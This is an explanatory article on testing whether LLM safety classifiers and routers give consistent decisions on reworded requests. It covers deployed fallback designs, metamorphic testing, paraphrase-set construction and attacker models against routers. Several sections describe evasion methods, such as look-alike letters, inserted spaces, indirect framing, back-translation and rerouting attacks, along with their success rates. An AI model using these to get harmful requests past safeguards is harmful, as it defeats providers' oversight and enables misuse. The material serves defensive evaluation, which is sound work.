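# Testing whether LLM safety routers and classifiers survive rewording

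## What safety routers and safety classifiers do

A safety classifier is a model that scores a request to a large language model (LLM), or the answer in progress, for harm. Some authors call it a guard model or a guardrail. Many LLM services run one alongside the model that writes the answers and use its score to decide whether the user gets an answer. Some services also use the score to choose which model answers, and the component that makes this choice is called a safety router. Providers use classifiers and routers because their newest models can help with dangerous work in biology and computer security, and they want to keep a few people from getting that help without withholding the model from everyone. How well this works depends partly on whether the classifier responds to what the user asks for or to how they word it.

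### From request to route

Take a harmless question. Captopril is a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom, and Anthropic, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), uses it to show how closely medicine and poison can sit together. Suppose a student asks Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, how scientists got from snake venom to captopril. A classifier turns the text into a number, say between 0 and 1, where a higher number means a stronger resemblance to requests that Anthropic wants to keep away from this model. The service compares the number with a threshold:

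> route(x) = the requested model, if s(x) < τ
>
> route(x) = the fallback or a block, if s(x) ≥ τ

Here x is the text under examination, s(x) is its score and τ is the threshold. The fallback is the model that answers in place of the requested one. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.31 leaves the student with Fable 5, and a score of 0.56 sends the question to a less capable model. (These scores are invented for illustration.)

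Deployed systems add several complications that matter to a tester. The text x usually includes more than the latest message. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Anthropic's classifiers also check memory, files, web search results and material from connected applications, so a user can trigger a block with content they never typed. A service may also run several classifiers at once, such as one for biology and another for cyberattacks, each with its own consequence. The decision can also come after the model has started answering. OpenAI serves two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, with classifiers that monitor the model itself during generation and can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

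How a request is checked can also depend on the account that sends it. In June 2026, OpenAI told users that a high volume of potentially risky requests could lead to temporary extra checks on every later request from the same account, including requests unrelated to biology or security. A tester who sends several hundred variants of one question from a single account may therefore trigger these checks partway through, so that later variants are checked differently from earlier ones.

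### Missed detections and false alarms

The rule can make two kinds of error. A missed detection is a harmful request that scores below the threshold and so reaches the strong model. A false alarm is a harmless request that scores at or above the threshold and so is diverted from the model the user chose. Lowering the threshold τ catches more harmful requests but also diverts more harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite. Only a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both errors at once.

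Anthropic designed its biology classifier to fire on clearly harmful requests and on dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. It also deliberately included a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. Anthropic counts diversions in that margin as false positives and accepts some of them for the sake of caution. A vaccine researcher's dual-use question going to the fallback is not a false positive in this sense, even if the researcher means no harm, because Anthropic trained the classifier to divert such questions. Anyone counting errors therefore needs the provider's written policy as well as a common-sense idea of harm.

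The number of false alarms also depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, that the classifier catches every one of them, and that its false alarm rate (the share of harmless requests it flags) is 1%. A million requests then contain 100 harmful ones, all of which the classifier catches. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which makes 9,999 false alarms, or about 100 for every catch. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged requests is harmful. In general,

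> false alarms per catch = f(1 − p) / (dp)

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, f is the false alarm rate and d is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches. If it catches only half of them, the ratio doubles to about 200. To get down to one false alarm per catch at this base rate, the provider would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

This arithmetic helps explain why a provider might prefer a fallback to a refusal, since people have less to complain about when they get a somewhat weaker answer than when they get none. It also shows why rewording matters for both false alarms and missed harmful requests. If a common, innocent phrasing raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%, the same million requests would produce about 5,000 more false alarms. A phrasing that the classifier misses could affect at most 100 requests in that traffic,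 but any one of them might do far more damage than all the false alarms combined.

### Three deployed designs

As of October 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, fall back to an Opus model when a safety classifier flags a request. The classifiers flag offensive security work, much dual-use biology, a narrow set of tasks in building frontier LLMs, and distillation attacks, including attempts to extract the model's summarized reasoning. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August to cut false alarms. When a classifier fires, the service reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead of falling back.

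Some newer Opus models have their own fallbacks, which Anthropic describes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The same request can therefore take a different route depending on which model it starts with.

| Requested model | Offensive security | Dual-use biology | Frontier LLM development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | an Opus model | an Opus model |
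| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | block, no fallback |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | no fallback | no fallback | block, no fallback |

Developers who use these models through the API get no automatic fallback unless they configure one. Without one, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success, along with a stop reason. A test script that checks only for error codes would record the block as an answer. Testing can also cost money, because Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those its biology classifier blocks. It charges for them to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

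OpenAI built a similar fallback for computer security. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced automated monitors for suspicious activity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, those monitors sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less cyber-capable model. The early version applied partly to whole accounts, and affected users could regain the stronger model by joining a programme that verified their identity. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

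It is unclear whether Codex, OpenAI's coding product, still reroutes requests in this way. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* described a different procedure for ChatGPT, Codex and the API, in which an extra automated check holds up the response, which then either continues or does not appear. The page doesn't mention a change of model, but it doesn't announce an end to the old rerouting either. A month earlier, OpenAI had let some users choose to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* described errors and temporary loss of access for the API, and added that Codex has different safeguards. A tester of OpenAI's current services should expect delays, errors and missing answers, and not count on a visible switch to a weaker model.

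In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safety router would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the trigger more broadly, as "sensitive and emotional topics", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He added that the router worked message by message and that each switch was temporary.

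Complaints followed, and The Decoder reported that harmless emotional or personal prompts often went to a stricter model, and that users learned of the switch only if they asked. The evidence came from one user's technical review and from others who saw similar results, so it shows that false alarms occurred but not how often.

On 3 October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI began sending these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead. OpenAI said this faster model now handled them as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. In December, Storyboard18 reported that OpenAI had removed automatic switching, at least for free users, and considered GPT-5.2 Instant good enough to handle sensitive conversations itself. OpenAI retired both GPT-5 models from ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, ChatGPT's chat mode ran mainly on GPT-6 Sol for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users and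 on GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users, and that month's *ChatGPT release notes* mention no safety router. The 2025 design is probably obsolete, but OpenAI has kept working on the underlying problem. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it announced updates to address risk that builds up over a conversation.

In the Claude and Codex designs, the safe route leads to a weaker model, chosen because it can do less in the field where misuse is dangerous. In ChatGPT, the safe route led to a more careful model, which at first was also the one OpenAI built for harder problems. A tester who assumed that the safe route always led to a smaller model would therefore have scored the ChatGPT router backwards. A missed detection in Fable 5 may give an attacker abilities that the fallback model lacks, whereas one in ChatGPT could leave someone in distress with a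 model less suited to the conversation, even if nobody tried to fool the router.

A provider that suspects misuse can also respond without changing the model. OpenAI says in *Safety overview* (2026) that it trained GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model, to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The model's name stays the same, so a test that records only which model answered would miss the change.

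### How cost routers differ

A cost router sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. GPT-5 launched with a similar router in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and the user's explicit intent. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and how often the answers were correct. The ChatGPT safety router was developed from the same component, so one piece of software can do both cost and safety routing.

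Most public research on whether routers withstand manipulation concerns cost routers, which estimate how difficult a request is and waste money or lower answer quality when they are wrong. Its methods are useful for safety routers, since in both cases someone changes the text and checks whether the route changes. Its numerical results apply less well, because a safety router acts on an estimate of harm, which may depend on quite different features of the text than difficulty does.

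Whether a user's phrasing should affect the routing also depends on the kind of router. OpenAI gives "think hard about this" as an example of a phrase that should influence the GPT-5 router, so a user who writes it and gets the reasoning model has used the product as intended. If a similar phrase got a dangerous request past a safety classifier, the provider would have a security problem.

Services also switch models for reasons unrelated to the request. When GPT-5 users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the models handled their requests. A tester who sends a long series of variants can easily reach such a limit, and has to distinguish those switches from the ones a classifier caused.

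### Why wording can change the score

Providers write their policies in terms of meaning. Anthropic sets out its biology rules in a document it calls the classifier's constitution, develops training data from that document, and trains the classifier on the data. The classifier learns whatever patterns in the text help separate requests it should flag from requests it should pass, including patterns in vocabulary as well as meaning. If the word "toxin" appears mostly in examples marked for blocking, it can also raise the score of an innocent question.

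The student from the earlier example might instead have asked how a toxin that crashes blood pressure became captopril. The answer would be much the same paragraph of medical history, but the question might score 0.56 instead of 0.31, which would change its route. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for putting each example on the correct side of the threshold. It doesn't guarantee that rewordings of one request receive similar scores unless the developer adds that requirement, and a small change in score can reroute a request close to the threshold.

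People can also use the same words for different purposes. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix a system or from someone who wants to break into it. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers exploit this kind of ambiguity by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Even a classifier that gave every paraphrase the same score could not reliably determine the user's purpose in such cases.

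OpenAI tells users that changing the wording of a request "does not change whether a request is allowed". This describes the policy, which a classifier can only approximate. In the same help article, OpenAI advises people with a legitimate request to try again with a narrower scope and without unnecessary detail. Anthropic tells users who switch back to Fable 5 that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. Such edits usually change what the user is asking for as well as the wording, so a successful retry does not by itself show that the classifier was reacting only to the wording.

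## Deciding what must stay the same, and against whom

A tester can't check whether a classifier is "robust to rewording" until someone settles which rewordings count, what must stay the same, and who is doing the rewording. A testable requirement might be that when one account sends two requests for the same thing to the same model with the same context, the service must give both the same route. A single pair that gets different routes violates this requirement, and the tester can count such pairs.

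Providers' documents supply a few requirements. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) examined the system cards (safety reports released with a model) of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They found 56 safety claims in the three areas they studied and judged that prompts could test 29 of them. They ruled out claims about a single component, such as a guardrail, because an outsider sees only the behaviour of the whole system. A provider's staff can test claims about a classifier because they can call it directly.

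Even when a claim is testable, a tester has to decide what counts as a failure. One claim in the study was that models occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts. A rewording that turns a refusal into compliance confirms that claim, but it would contradict a claim that the model refuses such requests.

### Testing without a correct answer

Software tests usually compare a program's output with the correct one, but for many programs the correct output isn't available. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, gave the example of a program that finds the shortest path through a large network. Checking that a path is the shortest is hard, but if every link runs both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. The tester runs the program in both directions, and if the two distances differ, at least one is wrong.

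This is metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two outputs when no correct output is known. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, illustrates it with squaring: if one number is the negative of another, their squares must be equal. For a classifier that routes requests, the basic relation is

> if x′ means the same as x, then route(x′) = route(x)

A tester can use any number of unlabelled requests to check whether rewording changes the route. When two routes differ, however, the check doesn't show which one is wrong, and a classifier that sends every request to the fallback always passes. The tester therefore still needs some labelled requests.

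The relation also holds only if x′ means the same as x. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran about 560,000 tests on three models, using 36 relations, and found an average failure rate of 18%. According to Terragni, about 62% of the 937 failures they checked by hand were real. In Moshood and colleagues' study, automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model refused a seed but seemed to comply with a variant, and human checkers confirmed only 19.

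Both studies required interpreting free text twice, first to decide whether the variant kept the original meaning and then to decide what the model's answer meant. A routing test still requires the first judgment but largely avoids the second, since two routes are either the same or different.

### From sentiment to hate speech

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted metamorphic testing to language models in a tool called CheckList. Its invariance tests change the input in a way that should not affect the prediction. When the testers swapped place names in messages to airlines, such as Cuba for Canada, Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the tests. CheckList's directional tests change the input in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. After the testers added an insult such as "You are lame."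 to a message, the same model's sentiment score became more positive by over 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. Those results date from 2019 and 2020, but both kinds of test apply directly to a safety classifier. For instance, adding a plainly stated harmful purpose to a request should never lower its harm score.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a suite of 3,728 short texts for testing hate speech classifiers. Every text has a fixed label, so this isn't strictly metamorphic testing, but the suite includes small edits that reverse the correct decision. For example, it pairs "I love immigrants" with "I hate immigrants". Of its 29 groups of texts, 18 contain hateful texts and 11 contain harmless texts with similar wording.

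The results show why a tester needs both. Perspective, a commercial classifier from Google Jigsaw, caught 98.6% of the texts that openly expressed hatred of a group, but correctly labelled only 3.8% of harmless texts built on a negation, such as "We shouldn't let [group] suffer". SiftNinja, another commercial product, correctly labelled 96.2% of those harmless texts but caught only 7.9% of the openly hateful ones. A classifier that labels nearly everything harmless will pass most invariance tests, because its decision hardly ever changes.

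Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, applied metamorphic testing to content moderation software. They picked out 121 toxic messages from 2,000 real ones that the senders had apparently altered to get past a filter, and turned the senders' methods into eleven relations. Each relation requires a toxic text to keep its label after an alteration, such as using look-alike letters, putting spaces inside words or placing innocent sentences around the toxic one. The most effective alterations got up to 83.9% of texts past Google's software, 51% past Baidu's and 82.5% past Huawei's. Two annotators gave a sample of altered texts an average of 4.51 out of 5 for toxicity, so the alterations had mostly left the meaning intact.

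Wang and colleagues chose their seeds only from texts the software had already flagged, so these rates measure its consistency on those texts. Google's software flagged 168 of 537 pornographic texts, so the test left out the other 369. A tester who selects seeds this way should report the original misses alongside the flip rate.

### Three expectations for a changed request

Suppose a service's written policy is to send questions about infants' health to a more careful model, and the seed question is "How much water should a newborn drink?" Three edits to this question each need a different expectation.

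- **The decision should stay the same.** "How much water should you give a newborn?" asks for the same information, so it should also go to the careful model.
- **The decision should change.** "How much water should a marathon runner drink?" shares most of its words with the seed but has nothing to do with infants. If it still goes to the careful model, the test has failed.
- **Either decision is acceptable.** "How much water should an 18-month-old drink?" may or may not concern an infant, and the policy doesn't define the term.

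An automated paraphrasing tool can easily produce an edit of the second kind by accident. If the tester labels it a paraphrase, a correct change of route will count as a failure.

Cases that the policy leaves open are harder to handle. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because people disagreed about which jokes were hateful. One of their interviewees called this "a value judgment thing". The provider of a safety classifier can't leave out every borderline request, since users will send them anyway. The tester can log when rewording changes the route of such a request without counting it as a failure. If many of these changes concern one topic, whoever writes the policy can decide how that topic should be handled. The tester should decide what result to expect for each case before seeing any scores, because they may be tempted to call a case borderline once the classifier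 has failed it.

Expectations may also need revising for each language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the suite to ten languages, drops the tests for reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

### What an attacker wants and knows

An ordinary user who rewords a request usually doesn't know that a classifier is involved, while an attacker rewords it to change the route. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) calls software that directs requests among LLMs a control plane, of which a router is a simple example. Control plane integrity means that an adversary's requests cannot subvert the control plane's decisions about which models to use.

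To make this precise, they start from a policy that the operator wants the router to follow. For a cost router it might be

> (requests sent to the strong model) / (all requests) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest share the operator is willing to pay for. An attack succeeds if it makes this false. In the easier version of the attack, the attacker can send anything. In the harder version, the attacker starts with a given set of requests and must keep the altered ones, or their answers, close to the originals. Tests with seeds and variants resemble the harder version, since the attacker still wants an answer to the original request.

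Shafran and colleagues tested cost routers and left the evasion of harm classifiers to future work. A safety router needs a different policy, such as "no harmful request gets an answer from the strong model". One misrouted request violates that policy, but it hardly affects a cost router that is allowed to send half its traffic to the strong model. An average that is good enough for a cost router may therefore be unacceptable for a safety router.

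*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three goals an attacker may have: raising costs by pushing easy requests onto an expensive model, worsening answers by pushing hard requests onto a weak one, and getting a harmful request to a less safe model. For the first two, the paper assumes the attacker intercepts other people's requests and adds text to them. For the third, the attacker is the user. Users can also have a financial motive, which Shafran and colleagues call arbitrage. If an application charges 2 cents a request and the strong model costs 5 cents when bought directly, a user who forces every request onto the strong model gains 3 cents each time.

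Zhang and colleagues assume that the weaker model is also the less safe one. With Fable 5, the weaker model is the safer one, so the test plan has to specify which change of route would benefit an attacker.

What the attacker knows determines how they can search for a wording that works.

| Attacker's knowledge | Common name | Method of search |
|---|---|---|
| The router's parameters | white-box | Calculate which edits move the score |
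| The router's scores | gray-box | Try edits and keep those that move the score |
| Only its behaviour | black-box | Send variants and see which model answers |
| Nothing about this router | box-free, or black-box transfer | Work from typical requests or from another router |

Terms for levels of access vary in meaning between papers. Ribeiro and colleagues use "black-box" for testing a system through its inputs and outputs alone. Shafran and colleagues use it for an attacker who has a different router to practise on and never queries the target before the attack. A test report should therefore state plainly what access the tester had.

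The switch notice in Claude's apps lets an attacker observe at least the router's behaviour. A provider can also test against stronger attackers with little extra work, because its staff already have the scores and parameters. An outsider might never discover a weakness that staff find with that access, but if staff search only by watching behaviour and find nothing, the classifier may still fail against someone who has the scores.

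### What to record

For every seed and variant, the tester should record the score, the decision and the model that answered. The score shows how close the request was to the threshold, and the decision shows what the classifier did. The tester needs to record the model separately from the decision because a service may switch models for reasons other than the classifier's decision, such as a usage limit. Testers outside the provider usually can't see the score, so they have to rely on the decision and the answering model.

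*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes the trouble professional evaluators had after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, because the model did not answer every task itself. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log event and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had replied. Through the API, they got a refusal and could either retry the task on Opus 4.8 or score it as a failure.

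Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, scored Fable 5 both with the fallback's answers included and with refusals counted as failures. Its overall Vals Index score was 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A reader who saw only the overall figures could not have known how often the classifiers intervened on science questions.

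Evaluators have also measured fallback in different units. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 fell back on 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, its benchmark of real-world work, and quoted Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions. For Fable 5.1, it reported that the fallback model produced about 4% of output tokens. These percentages can't be compared directly, because a session can contain many requests and a single answer can contain thousands of tokens. Testers can avoid this confusion by logging each request on its own line. Each line should also include the date and, if known, the classifier's version, because a provider can retune a classifier at any time.

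### A running example

A hypothetical service has one safety classifier, a threshold of 0.5 and a less capable fallback. The tester has 100 harmful and 100 harmless seeds, labelled according to the service's written policy, and ten paraphrases of each seed. That makes 2,000 paraphrases, or 2,200 requests including the seeds. Every paraphrase should get the same decision as its seed.

The captopril question is one of the harmless seeds. Its log might begin like this:

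| Request | Score | Decision | Model that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.31 | requested model | requested model |
| Paraphrase 1 | 0.56 | fallback | fallback |
| Paraphrase 2 | 0.29 | requested model | a smaller model |

Paraphrase 1 is a flip and, since the question is harmless, also a false alarm. Paraphrase 2 is neither, because the classifier treated it the same way as the seed. The service switched models because the tester's account had reached its usage limit.

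## Building the paraphrase set and checking its meaning

The running example assumed that the tester already had 2,000 paraphrases with the same meaning as their seeds. To get them, the tester chooses seeds for each category in the policy, pairs harmful seeds with harmless ones, generates variants, discards those that changed the meaning, labels the rest and freezes the set. A mistake at any step can look like a fault in the classifier or hide a real one.

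### Choosing and pairing seeds

The seeds should cover every category in the written policy, because a classifier may judge reworded requests consistently on fraud but not on biology. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) took its seeds from HarmBench and AdvBench, two public collections of harmful requests. Removing duplicates left 370 seeds, with 100 each on physical harm, cyber abuse and fraud, and 70 on violent wrongdoing.

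Near-duplicates are common in safety datasets. *Intent Laundering* (2026) compared two of these datasets with equally large samples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found more near-duplicates in the safety datasets at most similarity thresholds. Twenty near-copies of one request, with ten paraphrases each, make 200 test prompts but give little more information than ten. The safety datasets also repeated openly harmful trigger words that a real attacker would avoid, so a classifier could do well on them by recognising those words.

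Each harmful seed needs a harmless partner on the same topic, or the tester can't tell whether the classifier reacts to the topic or to the request. For example, a request about snake venom whose stated purpose is to poison someone could be paired with the captopril question. *GuardianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI that acts in physical settings, has 1,512 pairs of instructions with opposite correct verdicts. A model gets credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right, so a model that approves everything scores zero. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) adds a dual-use request between the harmless and malicious ones and includes four paraphrases of the dual-use request. A model then checks the intent of every prompt, and any group that still fails after revision is left out.

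The harmless half of the set is hard to write. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, replaced the harmful details of a request with harmless ones and kept the rest of the wording. Their automated judge accepted only 52% of the rewrites from one source of seed requests and 61% from the other. People with professional safety experience then reviewed a sample of the finished set. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. When they rejected a "benign" label, it was often because a softened or fictional version still read as harmful to them. A tester who trusted the benign labels would count some justified diversions as false alarms.

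### Six ways to generate variants

Testers can tell human writers exactly which details matter, but human writers are slow and expensive, so testers tend to use them for small sets. For example, in *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) added two groups of 15 to 18 handwritten paraphrases to their automatic ones.

**A language model** is much cheaper and can vary style freely, provided the instructions are strict. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) requires its generator to keep the intent, constraints, numbers, names and requirements, to stay in the same language, and not to answer the question. Instructions can also list the details that matter for a particular test. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Its generator had to preserve the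 animal, the object, the time each would spend in the rain and the order of the two options, and could not add hazards.

**Back-translation** translates a request into another language and back into English. Zhou and colleagues used Google Translate with languages unlike English. They started with Japanese, then tried Finnish, Arabic and others until a result differed enough from the original. Translation software doesn't refuse harmful text, but it may produce stiff English or lose a qualification.

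**Templates** separate the frame of a request from its harmful details. Neuwinger and colleagues had a model replace those details with labelled slots such as [illicit substance], reword or translate the frame, and refill the slots. One template can produce many requests, but they are not all paraphrases, since a request about a different substance may deserve a different decision.

**Mixed-language text** imitates people who switch languages within a sentence. Zhou and colleagues kept the English sentence structure and translated the noun phrases into Chinese.

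**Indirect framing** turns a direct request into a hypothetical or roundabout question. This requires restructuring the sentence, so Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, with instructions that suppressed refusals.

| Method | Cost | Variety | Risk of changing the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | High | Wide, within the authors' habits | Low with a second reader |
| Language model | Low | Wide | Moderate, and higher for harmful seeds |
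| Back-translation | Low | Modest | 8.1% lost the original intent |
| Templates | High at first, then low | Many details, few frames | Low for the frame, higher for the details |
| Mixed-language text | Low | Narrow | 5.9% lost the original intent |
| Indirect framing | Low | Large changes of form | 17.6% lost the original intent |

Zhou and colleagues got these percentages by having a model compare each variant with its seed. They are rough, but they suggest that indirect framing needs far more checking than back-translation. A tester can combine methods but should report each method's results separately, so that one bad generator doesn't distort the total.

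### When the generator refuses

A model trained to decline harmful requests may also decline to reword them, even when the rewording would reduce harm. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on rewriting hateful texts to remove the hate. The models refused 2.7% to 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Refusals were most common in a dataset that names many social groups. In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), a second, more detailed prompt did not stop all the refusals.

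A generator refuses some kinds of request more often than others. In *CausalDetox* (2026), Vicuna-13B produced valid toxic paraphrases for 99.57% of texts from ImplicitHate but only 88.4% of those from ToxiGen, a gap the paper attributes to ToxiGen's more explicit and aggressive texts. A paraphrase set built from the generator's successful outputs is therefore weighted towards milder requests, and gives the least information about the requests the provider most wants to stop.

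Suppose the generator in the running example refuses the 20 most explicit of the 100 harmful seeds. That leaves 800 harmful paraphrases, and the tester might generate 200 more from the other 80 seeds to get back to 1,000. The most explicit requests would still be missing, and readers couldn't tell that from the total. The tester should report how many seeds the generator refused in each category and paraphrase those seeds with a method that doesn't refuse.

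A generator may also produce a paraphrase that softens the request, for instance by turning a demand for instructions into an abstract question about the subject. The classifier may be right to let the softened version through, but the test will record a missed detection.

If the generator refuses to reword a text, its refusal can also end up in the set as a paraphrase. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used a second model to check whether each rewritten social media post could plausibly be a post. The model checked every text twice, and the paper counted a text as a refusal if either check flagged it. A tester can instead ask whether the text could be a user's request.

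### Checking the meaning

Suppose the service from the previous section, which sends questions about infants' health to a more careful model, receives the seed "Can I give my three-week-old honey for her cough?" The generator returns "Is honey all right for my daughter's cough?" The paraphrase is fluent and on the same topic, but it leaves out the age, which determined the label. Honey is dangerous for babies under one and a common cough remedy for older children. The classifier should therefore send the seed to the careful model, but without the age it may be right not to send the paraphrase there.

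A similarity score is the cheapest check, but it wouldn't reliably catch this. Zhou and colleagues used a score based on matching characters:

> similarity = 2M / T

M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. They accepted back-translations that scored between 0.30 and 0.88. Anything at 0.95 or above was nearly a copy, and anything at 0.30 or below might have changed the original meaning. The score helps find copies and nonsense, but it ignores how much each word matters. Changing "three-week-old" to "three-year-old" in the honey question gives a score of 0.94, even though the safe answer changes from no to probably yes.

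A language model can compare meanings more directly. Pinneri and Louizos tested their judge, the small model Qwen 1.5 4B, on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They counted a pair as equivalent if its average rating was at least 4. The judge found 57% of the equivalent pairs, and 64% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. When they accepted only verdicts in which the judge was at least 98% confident, 92% of the accepted pairs were equivalent, but the judge found just 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. A cut-off this strict leaves few paraphrases, probably the simplest ones.

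Even the stricter figure may be too generous for a safety test. A rating of 4 means two sentences are very similar with minor differences, and the baby's age might count as one. The judge's instructions should therefore name the details that determine the label. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) first discarded paraphrases that scored 0.95 or less for fidelity on a scale from 0 to 1. For texts that expressed a negative view, it then used a second judge with instructions to look for reversed or weakened meaning, such as hedging. The same instruction would be useful for harmful requests, where softening is a known problem.

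In early versions of Neuwinger and colleagues' pipeline, the safety-trained judge sometimes explained correctly that a variant was harmful and then gave the opposite verdict. These reversals caused most of the early rejections. The researchers fixed the problem by asking the judge for a separate yes or no on each criterion and combining the answers in code.

Using two judges from different developers reduces the risk that both miss the same errors. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) required several models to agree and added a filter based on natural language inference, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Five people also reviewed about 1,250 pairs. For the honey question, a tester could run such a filter in both directions on the statements behind the questions. "My three-week-old has a cough" implies "my daughter has a cough", but the reverse doesn't hold.

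People still need to check a sample. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which rewrites safety policies instead of requests, had three annotators compare 500 pairs on six points, including the exceptions a policy allows and how strongly it forbids something. A rewrite passed only if all three agreed that all six points were unchanged. Of the rewrites meant to keep the meaning, 97% passed at the first attempt, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

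A small sample can miss many bad paraphrases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* inspected 50 paraphrases and found no change of meaning. If a tester drew 50 at random from the 2,000 in the running example and found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be almost 6%, or about 120 bad paraphrases. Reviewers should also check paraphrases that didn't flip the decision, because if the meaning changed, the decision may have needed to change too. They shouldn't know which paraphrases flipped the decision, since that could sway their judgment.

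### Labelling and freezing the set

A paraphrase that passes these checks can inherit its seed's label. A variant in which a detail was deliberately changed, such as a refilled template, needs its label checked again. Neuwinger and colleagues gave every variant its seed's label, but acknowledge that a local extremist group or slur can make a request more severe than its seed.

Several models can label a large set by voting, but the tester must handle disagreements carefully. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) excludes an item if a confident majority contradicts its existing label or if the models fail to confirm an unsafe label. This may be sensible for training data, but in a test set it could remove the harmful requests that models find hard to recognise. A person should decide those cases, some of which will be requests that the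 policy does not settle.

The tester then freezes the set by saving the exact text of every variant, with its seed, generator, prompt, check results and label. Every classifier and every later version of it should receive the same strings. If the tester generated new paraphrases for each run, they couldn't tell a change in the classifier from a change in the test. The tester should freeze the set and decide the expected results before the first run.

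If some of the set will be used for training, the tester should split it by seed. Neuwinger and colleagues assigned 2,000 seeds to training and 500 to testing, along with everything generated from them. If they had split individual paraphrases at random, the test set would have contained rewordings of requests the model had been trained on.

### Five wordings of the same harmful requests

Zhou and colleagues used their frozen set to test whether one wording per request is enough to measure a model's safety accurately. They sent five versions of each of the 370 requests (the original English, the back-translation, a full Chinese translation, the mixed-language text and the indirect version) to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Every model got the same 1,850 strings and the same system prompt, with temperature set to zero.

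Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer gave useful help with the harmful task. On 185 answers, it agreed well with a human annotator. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Its agreement with GPT-4o on another sample was lower, at 0.67.

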